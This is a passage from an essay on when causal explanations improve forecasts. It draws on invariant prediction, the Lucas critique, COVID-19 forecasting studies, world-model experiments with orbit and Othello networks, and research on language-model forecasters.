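Economists can't run controlled experiments on recessions, so they have to rely on the variation in past data and look for relations that stayed the same while other things changed.

Suppose a health office finds that people make ten web searches for cough remedies for every new infection, and uses the searches to forecast infections. The forecasts are accurate until a television report triples the searches without changing the number of infections. The forecasts are then three times too high. Searches follow infections but don't cause them. The number of people an infected person meets does affect infections, so a forecast based on contacts should stay accurate after the report.

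Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure. It needs records from at least two settings, such as several cities, or one city before and after a change in the rules. The researcher doesn't need to know what made the settings different. For every possible set of predictors, a computer checks whether the relation to the outcome, including the spread of the leftover errors, is the same in all the settings, and discards the sets that fail. Under certain assumptions, mainly that no hidden factor influences the outcome, the predictors that appear in every remaining set are direct causes of the outcome, at a confidence level the researcher chooses.

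But the settings have to differ. If they are all alike, searches pass the test as easily as contacts do, and the procedure can't identify any causes. Fifty cities in the same two weeks of the same epidemic may be little more than one setting.

Peters and colleagues also assume that nothing changed the outcome except through the predictors. A lockdown that reduces infections only by reducing contacts satisfies this assumption, but a new variant of the virus violates it by changing how many infections each contact causes. A relation between contacts and infections that held through five lockdowns could therefore fail when the first variant arrives, and forecasters could not foresee this from the lockdown data.

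Christiano's score adds up the results from all past cases, ignoring which setting each case came from. Suppose one explanation leads the evaluator to give the right answer a probability of 0.94 in each of 1,000 cases, for a total score of −61.9 nats. With a second explanation, the evaluator gives the right answer 0.99 in the 900 cases from one setting and 0.6 in the 100 cases from another, for a total of −60.1. The search would choose the second explanation, although it does far worse in the smaller setting. Engineers could easily report the fit for each setting separately, and an evaluator who expected conditions to change should then prefer the first explanation.

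### Where an explanation runs out

If new cases started at 100 a day and grew by 10 per cent a day, they would reach a million a day after 92 days. In a city of a million people, the rule must fail before then, however well it fitted the first two weeks.

An explanation is safer to rely on if it includes the conditions under which it holds. For example, it might include the condition that the growth rate holds only while few people are immune, contacts stay the same and no new variant arrives. Adding these conditions doesn't worsen the fit if all the past cases meet them, and it makes the explanation more plausible because it claims less. The evaluator can also monitor the conditions and, if she learns that a new variant has arrived, switch to a vaguer forecast before the original forecasts go wrong.

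A search could exploit this by placing every past case that the explanation doesn't fit outside its limits. On a yes-or-no question outside them, the evaluator would have to forecast about 50 per cent, for a loss of 0.69 nats each time. That loss is still smaller than the loss from a confident mistake, so she should also penalise the explanation for unjustified exceptions.

Yuan and Liu likewise require researchers to state, before collecting data, the region where they want to know the law. If the researchers cared only about the circle at distance 1, the two laws of attraction would count as the same law. A forecaster could similarly list the kinds of new case she expects and check where the surviving explanations disagree.

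### When people act on the forecast

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that economic relationships can break down when governments try to exploit them. Economists had measured how people behaved under past policies and used the results to predict the effects of new ones. But people plan according to what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour the economists had measured. In the standard example, low unemployment had often gone with high inflation, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. Once workers and firms expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs faded.

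This is the Lucas critique. Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences. Peters and colleagues use statistics to look for something similar.

A published forecast can change behaviour in the same way. Suppose steady growth is the right rule, and on day 14 the health office announces that cases will quadruple again by day 28. Frightened people cut their contacts by 22 per cent. Each infected person then infects 1.28 others on average instead of 1.65, which halves the daily growth rate. On day 28 there are 8.2 times as many cases as at the start, instead of the forecast 16.4.

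The levelling-off rule had predicted 8.1. Anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that the rule was right and the health office was wrong. If people then relaxed and growth returned to its old rate, cases would reach 33 times the starting number by day 42, but the rule would predict 9.6 times.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, mention this kind of feedback among the difficulties of forecasting the pandemic. They evaluated forecasts that many teams submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The Hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in behaviour and policy, but most models relied on some assumption about these, and only 7 of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19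 policies and restrictions*, report that such changes made model forecasts less accurate.

An explanation in terms of contacts is a partial remedy, because it supports conditional forecasts, whereas a trend line gives only one number. Here there are two forecasts: 16.4 if people behave as before, and 8.2 if they cut their contacts by 22 per cent. But at most one of the conditions comes true, so the other forecasts remain unchecked.

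### What the orbit networks had learned

An AI system can also predict well without using the relation that continues to hold. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues predicted positions almost perfectly, but after some extra training, its answers about force did not follow Newton's law. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the same test, along with the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the test was not too hard.

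They also tried three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), all trained on large amounts of text that includes Newtonian physics. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models may well do better, but it suggests that a model can have learned a law from text and still fail to recognise a case of it.

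Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on records of games, and each network's top choice for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The network had kept roughly as much information about the board as its original training task required. Networks that extrapolated more in line with the true board also tended to do better on new questions about it.

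Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the conclusion about orbits, arguing that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They left the network as it was and looked for one fixed weighted sum of its internal activations that would match the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, this sum correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After extra training in the style of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. All the stars in the extra training data had the same mass, and the network partly lost its internal record of speed and distance while adapting to them.

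Extra training can also make a network look better than it was. In simulations of exploding stars, the original networks predicted poorly and their activations revealed almost nothing about the energy of the gas. After further training on the energy, a network estimated it with an error of 18 per cent, compared with 140 per cent for the weighted sum. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the task during the test.

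Their criticism of the method seems fair, but a successful weighted sum shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to predict, and the estimates of force were still off by about 25 per cent on average. Liu and colleagues trained orbit networks of their own. Even their network that fitted ellipses encoded the force fairly well, accounting for about 90 per cent of its variation, compared with 99.9 per cent for the network that saw only two past positions. They also found a flaw in the original design by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It did so only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out accurate distances or forces.

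For forecasting, it matters most whether a model uses the law to answer new kinds of question, not where it stores the law. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) examined this more broadly, with five network designs, eight kinds of physical process and 25 test conditions. How well the models performed depended heavily on the conditions. Pretraining, larger models and more complex training data sometimes helped, but did not reliably make performance robust to unfamiliar conditions.

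A 2021 experiment by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues suggests that explanations given during training can help. They trained simulated agents to pick the odd object out of a group. In one version, the odd object differed from the others in several ways at once, such as colour and shape, so the training didn't show which difference counted. Some agents also had to predict a sentence explaining the answer in terms of one feature. When the researchers later separated the features, these agents mostly chose by the one they had learned to explain. But whoever wrote the sentences already knew the right feature, and a forecaster usually doesn't.

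### Mechanisms against trend lines

All this assumes that a better explanation leads to better forecasts. The pandemic allowed a large-scale test of that assumption, because many teams used different kinds of model to forecast the same numbers every week. *Mechanistic* models represent how infections cause further infections, while *statistical* models extend patterns in the past numbers without any account of the disease.

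Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, compared statistical models with models that use knowledge about the disease, on daily cases in six large US states over the first year of the pandemic. The statistical models were at least as accurate on average and captured the ups and downs in case numbers better, so knowledge about the disease did not improve the short-term forecasts.

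The mechanistic models in this comparison used the *renewal equation*:

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{s \ge 1} w_s\, I_{t-s}$$

Here $I_t$ is the number of new infections on day $t$, $w_s$ is the share of onward infections that occur $s$ days after a person became infected, and $R_t$ is the average number of people each infected person infects. The equation is a sound explanation of how infections multiply, but it doesn't determine what $R_t$ will be next week. The forecast depends mostly on what people will do. A modeller who assumes that $R_t$ stays the same is extending the current trend, much as a statistical model does.

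Most real models combine data-driven and mechanistic methods. *Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) sorts the models on the Forecast Hub into data-driven, mechanistic and hybrid ones, and notes that most of the statistical models were becoming hybrids. A hybrid might estimate the infection rate statistically and use it in a simulation of the disease. The modellers' judgement also affects the forecasts. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used two partly mechanistic models designed to need as little human intervention as possible, but still acknowledged that the researchers' implicit assumptions had shaped the forecasts.

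Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks, and the Hub's combined forecast was more accurate than every model that contributed to it. This supports averaging over explanations, although nobody weighted these models by their plausibility. Deaths follow reported cases after a delay, and 24 of the 28 models drew on this knowledge of the disease by using case counts as an input.

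Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, because there is no equally good early signal for them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) compared the teams with a baseline whose central forecast was that last week's number would repeat. Only 7 of 22 teams beat it for states and territories, and 11 did for the whole country. Most teams were also overconfident. A 95 per cent range should contain the true number 95 per cent of the time, but some teams' ranges did so only 23 per cent of the time.

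The forecasts failed most during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when people needed them most. Fewer than half of the true numbers in those phases fell inside the 95 per cent ranges. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the combined forecast's range missed the reported number in most places, even one week ahead. So combining many models did not protect against a change that nearly all of them failed to predict.

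### What a forecaster's reasons are worth

Forecasting contests outside epidemiology also give little support to the idea that forecasters need a theory. Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of them, the M-competitions, since the early 1980s, mostly on business and economic data. In the early rounds, simple extrapolation did about as well as elaborate statistical models, and combining forecasts usually improved accuracy. A mixture of a standard smoothing formula and a neural network won the fourth round in 2018. Machine-learning methods led the fifth, which used Walmart sales figures, and like the earlier methods they involved no theory of why people buy things.

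The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from political experts and published the results in 2005. Experts who explained events through one big idea forecast less accurately than those who drew on many smaller ones. The big idea probably made their explanations clearer and more convincing, and people tend to overrate those qualities when they judge plausibility.

Some features of forecasters' written reasons are associated with accuracy. In 2022 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues analysed the reasons given in forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared the event with similar past events and weighed opposing considerations. A forecaster can use evidence in these ways without a deep explanation of the mechanism. The finding is a correlation, so a weak forecaster might not improve by writing in the same style.

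Evidence about AI forecasters needs more caution because it goes out of date quickly. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built a language-model system that searched the news, wrote out its reasoning and averaged several forecasts. On average, it was nearly as accurate as the combined forecast of human competitors. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

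It is less clear that models forecast better when their reasons sound better. In HypoBench, plausibility ratings predicted accuracy poorly. A model's stated reasons may also have played no part in its forecast. A simulation test would show whether someone else can forecast well from those reasons.

### When conditions change

Most of the contests above reward forecasts a few weeks or months ahead, when the recent past is a good guide. The case for explanations is stronger when something is about to happen that isn't in the past data. Even Banholzer and colleagues, whose statistical models did well, consider mechanistic models important for working out the effect of vaccines or new variants.

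Suppose, for example, that each infected person infects 1.65 others, and a trial has shown that a vaccine prevents infection completely. If 40 per cent of people receive it, each infected person will infect about $1.65 \times 0.6 = 0.99$ others, and the epidemic will stop growing. A forecaster who models the mechanism can use the trial result, even though somebody gathered it elsewhere for another purpose, but she couldn't use it with a trend line fitted before the first vaccination. She still has to assume that vaccinated people don't start meeting more often.

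*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020), a review, describes the same trade-off. Past trends usually limit what a statistical model can forecast, whereas a mechanistic model can predict something new if that follows from its parts. But with plenty of past data, the statistical model may do better, because every mechanism is a simplification and a complicated one can be very sensitive to its own errors.

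Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, fitted curves that level off to total reported cases in 251 regions at the end of March 2020. Accuracy was very high in nearly all regions after two weeks, high in most after a month, and still notable in the majority after two months. This is impressive for a formula that includes no information about viruses. But a single curve of this kind can only level off, so it could not have predicted a second wave.

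According to *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model*, a fitted formula can be expected to hold only while the situation stays the same. One that works during a lockdown should not be trusted after it ends. Mechanistic models can cover both periods, but they contain many unknown quantities that are difficult to estimate from epidemic data. Several combinations of values may fit the first period equally well but give different predictions for the second, as the two rules for case growth did.

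The evidence from longer forecasts is mixed. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compared models that covered many countries. Among models released in July 2020, the typical error rose from 1.8 per cent after one week to 24.6 per cent after twelve. The best worldwide forecasts at twelve weeks had an error of 23.7 per cent and came from a model that tracks people as they become exposed, infectious and then immune. Imperial College London's projections, also from an epidemic model, had an error of 98.8 per cent. Evidently, a model that describes how an epidemic spreads can still forecast badly if the numbers in it are wrong.

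A good mechanism also does not make a long forecast possible when the outcome depends on decisions nobody has made yet. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* attributes the short range of epidemic forecasts mainly to social and political dynamics, more than to noisy data.

A failed forecast therefore doesn't always count against the explanation behind it. The modeller may have described the disease correctly but guessed wrongly about the lockdown. To check, researchers can rerun the model with the contacts, vaccinations and variants that actually occurred, without refitting it to the case numbers. If the new forecast is accurate, the original error came from the guess about what people would do. If it is still badly wrong, the explanation has failed under conditions it was supposed to cover. This test doesn't work for a trend line, which has no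 inputs for these changes.
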